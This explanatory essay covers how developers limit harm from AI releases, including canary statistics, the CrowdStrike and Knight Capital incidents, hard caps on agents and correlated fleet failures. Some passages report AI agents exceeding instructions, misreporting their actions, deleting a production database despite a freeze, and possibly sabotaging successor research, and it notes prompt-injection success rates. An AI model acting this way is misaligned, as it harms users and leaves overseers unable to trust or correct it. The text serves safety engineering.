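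Both numbers were still in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) that December. They are missing from its replacement, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30. The company now says it estimates the probability and severity of each risk and proceeds only if the risk is "acceptable", but it gives no figure for "acceptable".

The old thresholds were weak, and a critic on the forum LessWrong called them "near-meaningless" in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. A model that lied in 49% of the MASK tests would have passed. The other threshold is a poor guide to actual harm unless one knows how many people ask restricted questions. If 1,000 people a day did so, a model just under the limit would answer almost 50 of them. Still, the critic could challenge the numbers only because xAI had published them, and publication also lets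 anyone see that xAI has since removed them.

The other developers that Stelling and colleagues reviewed are vaguer. All 12 scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and none expressed it as probability times severity. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it is unclear how high a probability of such harm the company would accept. Stelling and colleagues also conclude that no developer sets a measurable threshold for its safeguards. This is slightly too strong, given xAI's limit of 1 in 20.

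China has gone further than most countries in specifying how much harm to tolerate. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, the standard also requires services to refuse at least 95% of the test questions they should refuse and no more than 5% of legitimate ones. The limit on refusing legitimate questions is sensible because a model could otherwise meet the 95% requirement by refusing everything.

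The Chinese figures and xAI's old ones are pass marks for tests or samples. None of them limits how many people a deployed system may harm in a month, and they are far too loose to serve as error budgets. A tenth of the conversations in the running example would be a million a day.

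## Choosing the size and length of each release stage

Once a developer has decided how much harm to tolerate, it has to check whether a new version stays within that limit, preferably before most people are using it. Testing before release is not enough because, as Google explains for ordinary software, a test environment never exactly matches the real one and tests rarely cover every situation, so some defects get through. In a staged rollout, the first release serves as one more test, and the developer has to choose how many people to include and how long to wait before expanding it.

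### The canary procedure

For a canary release, the developer first chooses a group whose use of the system resembles everyone else's, usually by picking users at random. The developer of an AI assistant should assign each user, rather than each conversation, to a version. Otherwise someone could get bad advice from the new version on Monday and act on it after talking to the old version on Tuesday, and the developer would attribute the harm to the old version.

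The remaining users stay on the old version and serve as the control. In Google's example of a faulty canary, the overall error rate of 1% could have many causes, but comparing the two groups shows that the new version fails a fifth of the time and the old version hardly ever does.

Some teams instead replace the old version everywhere and compare the days before the change with the days after. Google considers this risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any measurement. Suppose the old version harms 100 people a day on weekdays and 200 a day at weekends, when people bring more personal troubles to the assistant. A developer who switches everyone to an equally safe version on Saturday morning will see harm double and may roll back for no reason. If the developer switches on Monday to a version that is twice as harmful, the count stays at 200 a day and nobody notices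 the change. Keeping a control group on the old version during the same days avoids this problem because the weekend affects both groups.

The developer must next choose what to measure. Google recommends ranking possible measures by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, then keeping the top few, perhaps a dozen at most. Failed requests and slow responses are good measures for a web service, but processor use is a poor one because it can rise without affecting anybody. Extra measures also add false alarms. If each of 12 independent measures wrongly fails a good version 1% of the time, about 11% of good versions will fail at least one, and staff may start to ignore the canary. For the assistant, the developer should count harmful conversations directly, since measures of user approval can make a worse version look better, as happened in OpenAI's comparison tests of a GPT-4o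 update in 2025.

The hold time is how long the canary runs before the developer decides whether to continue the rollout. A team that releases every day cannot hold each version for a week without running several canaries at once, which Google strongly advises against because they can distort each other's results. The hold should include busy hours, since some faults appear only under heavy load. It must also be longer than one unit of work. Serving a web page takes seconds, but if an AI agent spends three days on a task, a two-day canary ends before the first task does. The period measured must also fit within the hold, since a 30-minute canary judged by errors over the past hour can fail because of something that happened before it began.

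Finally, the developer promotes the version to a larger group or rolls it back. Google has automated the comparison for much of its software with a central service that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day and returns a pass or fail for each. The service adjusts to what is typical for each program, so if engineers keep resubmitting a change that fails, the bad behavior eventually counts as normal and the change passes.

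Developers can also test a new version without exposing users to it by sending it copies of live requests and discarding its responses, which Google calls traffic teeing. Reviewers could compare the discarded responses with the ones users received. However, this works properly only for the first reply in a conversation, because after that the user is responding to the old version. Traffic teeing is also dangerous for agents that take actions, since a copied payment request could make the payment twice.

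### Counting harms in a canary

Google's automated service needs at least five minutes of data. In that time, a 1% canary of the assistant would handle about 350 conversations, and the faulty version would have only a 3% chance of harming anyone.

In a full day, the canary handles 100,000 conversations. The faulty version causes 10 harms on average, and the old version would cause 1. The actual counts vary by chance. If harms are independent, they follow the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. When the average is m, the probability of exactly k harms is

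P(k) = mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ ÷ k!

Suppose the developer decides in advance to stop the release at 5 or more harms. The faulty version has about a 0.03 probability of causing 4 or fewer, so this rule catches it within a day with probability 0.97. A version as safe as the old one causes 5 or more with probability 0.004. Other thresholds give a different balance between the two errors:

| Stop the release at | Probability of stopping the faulty version | Probability of stopping a version as safe as the old one |
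|---|---|---|
| 3 or more harms | 0.997 | 0.080 |
| 5 or more harms | 0.971 | 0.004 |
| 8 or more harms | 0.780 | 0.00001 |

If the developer tests a new version every day, a threshold of 3 will stop a good one about every 12 days, and a threshold of 5 about once every nine months. A faulty version that passes this stage will probably be stopped at the next. At 2% of traffic, the daily average is 20 for the faulty version and 2 for a good one, and stopping at 7 or more catches the fault with probability above 0.999. Retrying weakens the test, though. If the developer submits a faulty version for five one-day trials at the earlier stage, with a threshold of 5, it has a 14% chance of passing at least one.

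The test depends on the number of conversations, so a smaller canary can run for longer and a larger one can finish sooner. The size matters more once the correction lag is included. The table shows the faulty version's average harm if staff need another day to count the harms and act:

| Share of traffic | Time to reach 100,000 conversations | Harms by then | Harms after another day |
|---|---|---|---|
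| 0.1% | 10 days | 10 | 11 |
| 1% | 1 day | 10 | 20 |
| 10% | 2.4 hours | 10 | 110 |
| 100% | 14 minutes | 10 | 1,010 |

A team that reacts slowly should therefore start small, although at 0.1% even a good version has to wait ten days. Another problem with a large, short canary is that 2.4 hours may cover only the morning in one part of the world.

All of this assumes that the developer learns of every harm. If it learns of only 1 in 10, a 1% canary has to run for ten days to produce the same evidence, and the faulty version will have harmed about 100 people by then.

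Small deteriorations are also hard to catch. A version twice as harmful as the old one causes 2 harms a day in the canary, and the rule of 5 has only a 5% chance of stopping it. To detect it about as reliably as the original fault, the developer would need to run the canary for 30 days and stop at 46 harms. At full release, that version would harm an extra 100 people every day.

A series of small changes can do the same damage. Ten releases that are each 10% more harmful than the last make the assistant 2.6 times as harmful, and comparing each release with the previous one is unlikely to stop any of them. Google recommends also checking absolute measures, such as service-level objectives, because the canary and the control can get worse together. An error budget would show the decline, as long as the developer doesn't reset it to match each new version.

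### Harms that have not yet appeared

A canary may run without a single case of the harm that the developer fears most. If the harm has probability p per conversation, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before such a clean run became less than 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after n trials without a harm, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. If 1% of traffic is 100,000 requests a day, then after a day without harms at that stage, the rate could still be about 3 in 100,000, which would mean about 300 harms a day at full release.

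A small, short canary release will probably miss harms that are severe but rare. Suppose the new version gives fatal advice in 1 of every 10 million conversations, or once a day at full release. A 1% canary that runs for a week covers 700,000 conversations and has a 93% chance of seeing no deaths. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, the developer would need 30 million conversations without a death, which would take 300 days at 1%. Full release would reach 30 million conversations in three days, but if the rate were 1 in 10 million, an average of three people would die in that time.

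The rule is more useful for deciding how quickly to expand. If each stage lasts a day and the next has ten times the traffic, a first stage with no observed harms is consistent with up to 30 in the second. If the developer doubles the traffic each time, the second stage can cause up to 6, and the limit for later stages falls toward 3 as evidence accumulates. Expanding from 1% to everyone takes a week with doubling and two days with tenfold increases. Waiting a week seems reasonable if the possible harm is serious but tolerable in small numbers. If even one case is unacceptable, slowing the rollout isn't enough, and the developer has to prevent the harm some other way.

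### CrowdStrike's unstaged update

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released new attack-detection rules for its Falcon software without stages, sending them to every machine that was online and running a recent version. Falcon runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the rules 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks.

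According to CrowdStrike's root-cause report, published that August, the format for the rules had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the last field, so the software had never needed the missing value. One of the July rules did need it, so the software read past the end of its data and Windows crashed. An automated checker had approved the update because it was written as if there would be 21 values.

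CrowdStrike had used this format since March without trouble, but none of those earlier updates had used the 21st field. Applying the rule of three to that record might have given false reassurance, because clean trials are evidence only about conditions like those in the trials.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, but sent out detection rules quickly to protect customers against new attacks. A canary release would have caused very little delay, because machines crashed soon after receiving the file and a few hundred of them would have revealed the fault within minutes. Even if CrowdStrike had still taken the full 78 minutes to withdraw the file, sending it to only 1% of the affected machines would have limited the crashes to about 85,000.

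Withdrawing CrowdStrike's update did not repair the machines that had already installed it. Many could no longer start normally, so staff had to delete the faulty file by hand on each one. According to CrowdStrike, about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by July 29, 2024, ten days after the release. When a rollback leaves the damage in place, limiting how many machines first receive an update matters more than withdrawing it quickly.

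CrowdStrike now tests new rules on a canary group, then releases them to successively wider groups, with time to collect data at each step. It also corrected the checker, made the software confirm that a value exists before reading it, and gave customers more control over when they receive new rules. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, still had outages in 2025 after sending changes across its network all at once.

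The case is strong evidence for staging, but the fault was unusually easy to detect because a crashed computer is obvious and almost every exposed machine was at risk. The assistant's faulty version harms a user in one of every 10,000 conversations, and the developer may never hear about the harm.

### Staged and withheld releases of AI models

OpenAI made an early attempt at a staged release in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2, which it worried people would use to produce fake news and spam. In February it released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full version with 1.5 billion in November. At that point, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

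These stages differed from a canary release in two ways. Each stage was a different model, so good experience with a small one was weak evidence about the next. Anyone could also download the models, so OpenAI could not roll back a release. The delay gave outside researchers time to study misuse and ways of detecting generated text, but two graduate students published their own version of the largest model in August, months before OpenAI released it.

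In 2026, the leading American companies mostly keep their strongest models on their own servers, so they can restrict access and withdraw a model later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research in isolated environments, internal deployment and external deployment. Google DeepMind has limited external access to selected users. Its Gemini 4 Carbon was restricted this way in October 2026, when it took first place on a model performance index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

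OpenAI planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but canceled the release after internal tests. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the model could exceed a user's instructions and then fail to describe accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

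Stopping at this point caused users little disruption, since none of them had the model. A canary release might also have been a poor way to find the second fault. A user whose agent deletes the wrong files and reports success won't know to complain until they discover the files are missing, so the developer would have undercounted harms, especially in the first days.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers will hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic has held models back at several points. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect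 dangerous requests. It also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. This stage is unusual because it limits what people do with the model instead of how many people have it. It makes sense if the worst outcome is that a fault in one model affects the design of the next.

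How much 14 days can reveal depends on what the model does in that time and how closely people look. Suppose it completes a million tasks, none of them research on its own successors, without any sabotage, and reviewers would have noticed if there had been any. By the rule of three, the sabotage rate could still be up to 3 per million tasks at 95% confidence. At that rate, the model would sabotage about 30 tasks if it went on to do 10 million tasks of research on its successors. The real risk could be higher, since the model has not yet done that kind of work.

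The wait also slows AI development, which is part of its purpose. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that if Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout, full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests for legislation would delay it by about two months. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait. Competition puts pressure on companies to keep the wait short. Anthropic has separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

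### When the first users differ from later ones

A company may have good reasons to release a model to selected users first, such as preventing misuse, helping customers it trusts or learning from experts. But these users are not a random sample, and the statistical analysis of a canary release depends on having one.

Suppose all of the faulty assistant's harm falls on people in a mental health crisis, who account for 1% of conversations. The faulty version then harms 1 in 100 of them. A random canary with 100,000 conversations a day includes 1,000 with people in crisis and produces 10 harms, as before. If the developer chooses business customers instead, perhaps only 100 conversations are with people in crisis, and the average is 1 harm a day, the same as a good version would produce. The rule of 5 therefore lets the faulty version through 99.6% of the time, and at full release it harms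 1,000 people a day.

If the developer knew that crisis conversations were ten times rarer in the canary, it could correct for this by multiplying the harm by ten, although one harm is too little evidence for a reliable estimate. A better plan is to add a separate stage for vulnerable people, with closer supervision and a lower threshold. That stage still puts some of them at risk, so it should come after the version has passed with everyone else.

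Even a random sample can mislead if the system's effects depend on how many people use it. When a recommender reaches 1% of viewers, video makers have little reason to change their titles to suit it. Once it reaches everyone, they have reason to, and the misleading titles that YouTube had to deal with may appear only then. The canary also tests one fixed version, so if the system keeps learning from its users after promotion, the version in use is no longer the one the developer tested. A harm that takes months to appear won't show up in a hold of a few days, however well the developer chose the group.

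Misuse is harder still to sample, because attackers choose when to act. Suppose five of the assistant's users have the skill to get around its safeguards and would publish the method. A random 1% canary has about a 5% chance of including any of them, and a group of trusted customers probably includes none. If one of the five publishes the method after full release and thousands of people copy it, the harm rate can jump overnight. The rule of three assumes a constant rate, so its bound doesn't cover such a jump.

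The stakes are highest for models with dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that, given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A month of harmless use by trusted security firms would provide almost no evidence of what criminals would do with it.

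Developers therefore need people who try to cause the harm before release. These testers can make thousands of deliberate attempts, many more than would occur by chance in a small canary release, though they may still miss what a larger and more motivated public finds. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access to its models similar to what employees have. Anthropic's pause on general release follows the same reasoning, because it ends when the classifiers are good enough rather than after a set number of days without incident.

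## Capping what a single system can do

A staged release limits how many people a faulty version reaches, but one faulty machine can still do a lot of damage. On August 1, 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a technician failed to update one of eight servers. A hard limit on the firm's positions could have kept the loss to a small fraction of that.

### The Knight Capital loss

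*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to Power Peg, a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003, nine years before the loss, but had left on its servers. Power Peg was part of SMARS, Knight's order router, which filled each customer's order by sending a series of smaller orders to exchanges. Power Peg counted the shares traded so far and stopped once the customer's order was full. In 2005, programmers moved the counting function to another part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg, if used, would have kept trading after an order was full.

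In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. Its programmers meant to replace Power Peg with new code, and they reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed the eighth server and nobody checked the work, so the flag still started Power Peg there. Installing in stages probably could not have revealed the mistake, because no orders carried the flag until the exchange's program began on August 1.

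Starting at 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, Power Peg processed 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, SMARS made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It also had a short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own and had to buy them back. The trades helped move the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5%, so other investors also gained or lost money.

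Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening, so detection was not the main problem. But they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. That restored a version still containing Power Peg, so flagged orders started the same runaway trading there too.

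### What the market access rule required

The SEC (2010) had already adopted a rule against this kind of accident, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The rule, as published in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over a pre-set credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that break price or size limits, either singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep the financial controls under its own "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot loosen them.

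Knight had several controls, but none could stop SMARS. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that blocked orders. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, did not display the limits and sent no automatic alerts. On August 1 the tool also fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. A cap on order prices did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212. Knight also had no check comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which could have caught the fault as soon as SMARS traded more shares than a customer had asked for.

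Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when their losses passed a limit. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when staff left test data in a system that quoted prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could send erroneous orders. Its compliance reviews listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

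### What a cap would have saved

The $3.5 billion and $3.15 billion positions total $6.65 billion over 45 minutes, or about $148 million a minute. If Knight had checked each order against a $200 million cap before sending it, SMARS would have reached the cap in 81 seconds at that rate. The loss would have been about $14 million, or 3% of the actual loss, since $200 million is 3% of $6.65 billion.

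This estimate assumes that positions grew at a steady pace and that losses scale with their size. The cap must also count orders that SMARS has sent but exchanges have not yet filled, which Knight's limits for its trading groups did not do. The choice of what to measure matters even more. A gross limit adds the shares bought and the shares sold short, while a net limit subtracts one from the other. Knight's net position was only about $350 million, so a net cap of the same size would have taken much longer to stop it:

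| Cap checked before each order | Time until SMARS stops | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million, gross | under 1 second | $0.1 million |
| $200 million, gross | 81 seconds | $14 million |
| $200 million, net | 26 minutes | $263 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The assumption about losses probably overstates them for the smaller caps, because a small position moves prices less and costs less to unwind. Under a gross cap, the assumption of a steady pace affects the times more than the losses. If SMARS had traded ten times as fast, it would have hit the $200 million gross cap in 8 seconds with the same position. The great advantage of a hard limit over human intervention is that it limits the position however fast the system trades. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for safe correction, the danger grows with a system's speed multiplied by the time between corrections.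 A cap on the total bounds that product directly, so it works even if nobody knows the speed or the time. It also works before anyone has found the fault, which Knight's staff spent most of the 45 minutes looking for.

A $2 million cap might have stopped ordinary business, even though it looks best in the table. SMARS handled about 1% of all trading in listed American shares, and the account held positions from several sources.

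### Kinds of limit and what gets past them

Caps on amount can apply to one action or to a running total. *RATION* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents' access, distinguishes a limit on the value an agent may use in one tool call from a limit on the total it may accumulate over many calls. An agent with a cap of $100 per purchase and no total cap can buy a $500 item in five parts, or make 1,000 unnecessary purchases of $99.

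On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of shares typed the amount into the field for the number of units and created an order for $444 billion. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion and let the other $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error* quotes the regulator's finding that Citigroup had no hard block that would have rejected the whole order.

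Citigroup warned the trader with a pop-up alert. The TRADE's *Trader’s error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty* reports that the alert contained 711 messages, with only the first 18 lines immediately visible. The alert mixed hard blocks with soft ones, which a user can override, and the trader overrode it. A limit is weak if it depends on a user scrolling through a long alert to read the warning.

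The algorithm sold only $1.4 billion before the trader canceled, less than 1% of what it had received, because it was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day. A rate cap also gives people time to react. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to limit how many messages their algorithms send, and to disable a system automatically after a set number of repeated executions. If Knight had stopped SMARS after 1,000 trades per customer order, it would have made at most 212,000 trades, about 5% of the actual number. But a rate cap only slows harm that nobody notices. An agent limited to ten emails an hour can still send 960 during a four-day correction lag, and one email may be enough to leak a company's secrets.

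Permissions limit what a system can touch. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may trade shares of Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple but not options or futures, even if its account and broker would allow them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found 16 commercial or other production systems that let people restrict which files, tools or networks an agent can reach, making this one of the two most common kinds of human control in its sample. Such limits are good at stopping actions that are far from the task. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites an incident in which an agent set out to clear a project's temporary files and erased an entire drive. It could not have done this with access to the project's folder alone. Permissions do little to prevent harm inside the permitted area, such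 as an agent filling customer records with errors when its job is to edit them.

Agents that create other agents can multiply every one of these caps. Suppose an agent may spend $100 and gives each sub-agent a separate $100 allowance. If it can create at most five sub-agents, the total is $600. But if each of those can create five more, and each of those another five, 156 agents can spend $15,600 in total. The cap on the number of agents therefore has to cover the whole tree.

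A shared budget is safer. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a sub-agent can reach only what its parent can reach, and each resource has a score between 0 and 1 for the damage its misuse could do. An agent may use a resource only if

damage score ≤ ceiling − budget already used

With a ceiling of 1, an agent that has changed three ordinary files, scored at 0.2 each, can no longer touch the customer database, scored at 0.6. The paper proves that, under these rules, a sub-agent's possible damage never exceeds its parent's. This result requires a budget that accumulates along the chain as well as narrower permissions. The system must update the budget before each action, or two sub-agents could both spend the same last $100. The guarantee also depends on how accurate the scores are, and somebody has to assign them before knowing how an agent will go wrong.

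Engineers can also divide a service into cells, which are separate copies with their own servers, data and customers. Knight's eight servers were not cells, because they all traded with the same firm's money. If each had been a cell with its own $25 million cap, the faulty server would have lost less than $2 million by the earlier arithmetic, and the other seven could have kept serving customers. The main weakness of cells is that a single change can put the same fault in all of them. Knight's staff would have done this when they removed the new code from the healthy servers, and the combined positions could have reached $200 million again. For the assistant in the running example, ten cells would limit the harm from a corrupted database to a tenth of users, but would not limit the harm from a bad model that runs in all ten.

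Each kind of limit misses something, so engineers usually combine them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes nested layers, with an agent's program running in an isolated environment and further limits on files, network access, request rates and spending. Knight had controls in the systems that fed SMARS but too few at the point where orders left SMARS, which suggests checking that at least one layer sits immediately before the action.

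### Limits that exist only in the prompt

Many developers of AI agents write the limits into the prompt, the model's written instructions. *Agent Contracts* (2026) calls this soft enforcement, because the agent may ignore or exceed the limit. In hard enforcement, a separate program tracks what the agent uses and halts it regardless of the model's output. The program in that paper updates its count after each action, which is adequate for web searches but not for large payments. An agent with $100 left could spend $5,000 in one purchase before the program halted it.

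*Bounded Loops* gives an example of soft enforcement failing. In July 2025, an agent deleted a company's production database during a code freeze. It had received and acknowledged an instruction not to touch the database, but no software enforced the freeze.

*Bounded Loops* reports that its own spending cap was also not enforced, even though everything an operator could inspect looked correct. The defect cost nothing because the system was a demonstration. The paper recommends asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement. If Knight had asked this about its $2 million limit, it would have found that no test checked whether the limit was enforced.

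Trading agents built on language models are a good test of whether developers have learned from Knight, because their designers know that markets are dangerous and that rules for ordinary trading algorithms already exist. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic designs, seven of which had released their code. None of the seven had code outside the model that enforced a loss limit or a position cap. In TradingAgents, the most widely used, the only loss limit is a field that the model fills in when it writes its report. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a loss limit, but the released code contains neither.

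These programs are research prototypes, and none of them can place an order with a broker. The gap becomes dangerous when somebody connects one to a real account. Robinhood, an American brokerage, reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. A broker's controls under the market access rule would still apply, but a threshold that protects the broker may be much too high to protect one customer's savings.

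Wang and Saxena want limits set outside the prompt mainly because outsiders can influence what the model reads. A trading agent takes in news and social media posts, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. In one published test, such attacks succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 11% to 30% of cases. An attacker who can make a model abandon its task can also make it ignore a limit set in the prompt. Hidden instructions can't affect a program that rejects any new position above 2% of the portfolio, because the program doesn't process the news. For the same reason, they want the program to take prices from the broker rather than from the model's summary. This argument is convincing for agents well beyond finance, and it applies even without an attacker, since a model can also misread or forget an instruction.

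*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, also calls for exposure checks, position limits and kill switches outside the model's reasoning. It finds that papers often mention such mechanisms but rarely describe them in enough detail for others to reproduce. Some of the newest studies do better, for instance by making the rules for closing a losing position explicit and adjustable.

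They also point out that some prototypes use a language model to translate a written policy into rules for software to enforce, which brings the model's unpredictability into the one layer that should be predictable. They recommend testing the translated rules against fixed cases. *RATION* also has a model extract limits, but only from the user's request, and instructs it not to add any the user did not state. This avoids needless restrictions, but a user who forgets to mention a budget gets no spending cap from that step.

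### The cost of a low cap

A cap low enough to be safe may make a system useless. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that an agent with a tightly restricted scope is far less general purpose, and recommends the approach for simple tasks such as processing claims or giving customers standard answers. Much of the commercial appeal of agents lies in tasks that are not this simple.

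Even for a simple task, the cap has to allow for the busiest legitimate day. Suppose a company's purchasing agent normally spends $2,000 a day but sometimes needs $10,000. A cap below $10,000 would block legitimate purchases on the busiest days. With a $10,000 cap, a faulty agent could spend $40,000 if people took four days to correct it, five times the usual amount. The company could reduce this by setting a lower cap and having a person approve anything above it, but that would delay some purchases on busy days.

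Caps can also make a system more useful. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* notes that OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI can work without asking for approval because it runs in an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do.

Wang and Saxena's simulated market gives some evidence on the trade-off. They measured how three language models make trading decisions, then gave simulated agents the same behavior and 300 shares each. In one crash, the price fell 9.2% without any agents and 17.3% when 400 agents based on a DeepSeek model joined the selling. Capping positions at 300 shares and stopping any agent from trading once it had lost 3% brought the fall back to 9.2%. The 300-share cap also prevented agents from adding to their starting positions. Raising it to 600 let them buy again and changed the depth of the crashes by at most 0.1 percentage points, so in this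 case the tighter cap restricted buying with almost no benefit.

What agents did at the limit mattered more than its exact level. When agents had to sell their shares at a 3% loss instead of halting, 400 of 450 simulated shocks ended with the price down by more than half, because each round of sales pushed more agents past the limit. Stopping can also be unsafe, for example when an agent controls a moving vehicle, so developers have to decide in advance what a system should do when it reaches a limit.

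Caps are harder to set for optimizers. An ordinary bug may stay well below a limit by luck, but an agent whose score rises with spending will tend to use its whole allowance every day and split any purchase that exceeds the per-purchase cap into smaller ones. Developers should therefore assume that an optimizer will cause all the damage a cap permits, and set the cap at a loss they could accept.

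Software can cap only the harms it can count. The assistant in the running example harms people by giving bad advice. It gives good and bad advice through the same permitted action, sending a message, so a cap on messages would reduce both equally. A filter could block some dangerous answers, but it has to judge what they mean, so it can make mistakes that a spending cap cannot.

Actions that are permitted and harmless individually can still cause harm together. Another of Wang and Saxena's simulations used a fake headline about regulators investigating a company. Without limits, 400 agents crashed the market every time. With the hard limits, the price still fell by at least 5% in 6% of runs, because the agents sold before any of them had lost enough money to trigger a halt. Each agent sold only its own 300 shares, as its limits allowed. Capping their combined sales would have required someone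 who could see every agent's sales.

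## When many copies of one model fail together

If a company caps each of its agents at a loss of $1,000, a thousand agents can still lose $1 million. This matters little if the agents fail independently, because only a few will fail at any one time. But copies of one model have the same weights (learned parameters), often follow the same prompt and receive the same updates. A fault in any of these reaches every copy and can make many of them fail at once, which is called a correlated failure.

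Suppose each of the thousand agents has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, and an agent that fails loses its full $1,000. If failures are independent, ten agents fail in an average month and the expected loss is $10,000. The standard deviation, which measures how much the loss varies from month to month, is

$1,000 × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $3,100

The company will therefore hardly ever lose more than $20,000. Now suppose the 1% is instead the chance of a fault that all the agents share. The expected loss is still $10,000, but the company loses nothing in 99 months out of 100 and $1 million in the other.

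Most real fleets probably fall between these extremes. Correlation measures how far failures coincide, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if the agents always fail together. With n agents and an average correlation of ρ, the fleet's average loss varies as much as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent agents. For the thousand agents, this gives:

| Correlation | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent agents |
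|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $3,100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | $10,000 | $31,600 | 10 |
| 1 | $10,000 | $99,500 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the benefit of having many agents. To keep the worst case below $100,000 with individual caps alone, the company would have to cut each agent's cap to $100, which might make the agents useless.

### A loss that a larger fleet does not reduce

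Two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study such fleets mathematically. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst outcomes, here the worst 5%. In their model, each agent's loss has two parts, one from a shared fault that strikes the whole fleet and one that is independent of the other agents. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

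(loss from the shared fault × its probability ÷ 0.05) + average independent loss

For the purchasing agents with a shared fault, this is $1,000 × 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or $200 per agent, which is 20 times the expected loss of $10. If the agents failed independently, the figure would be about $17 per agent in a fleet of 1,000 and would fall toward $10 as the company added agents. In the paper's example, the expected loss is 0.18 units per agent and the floor is 0.75.

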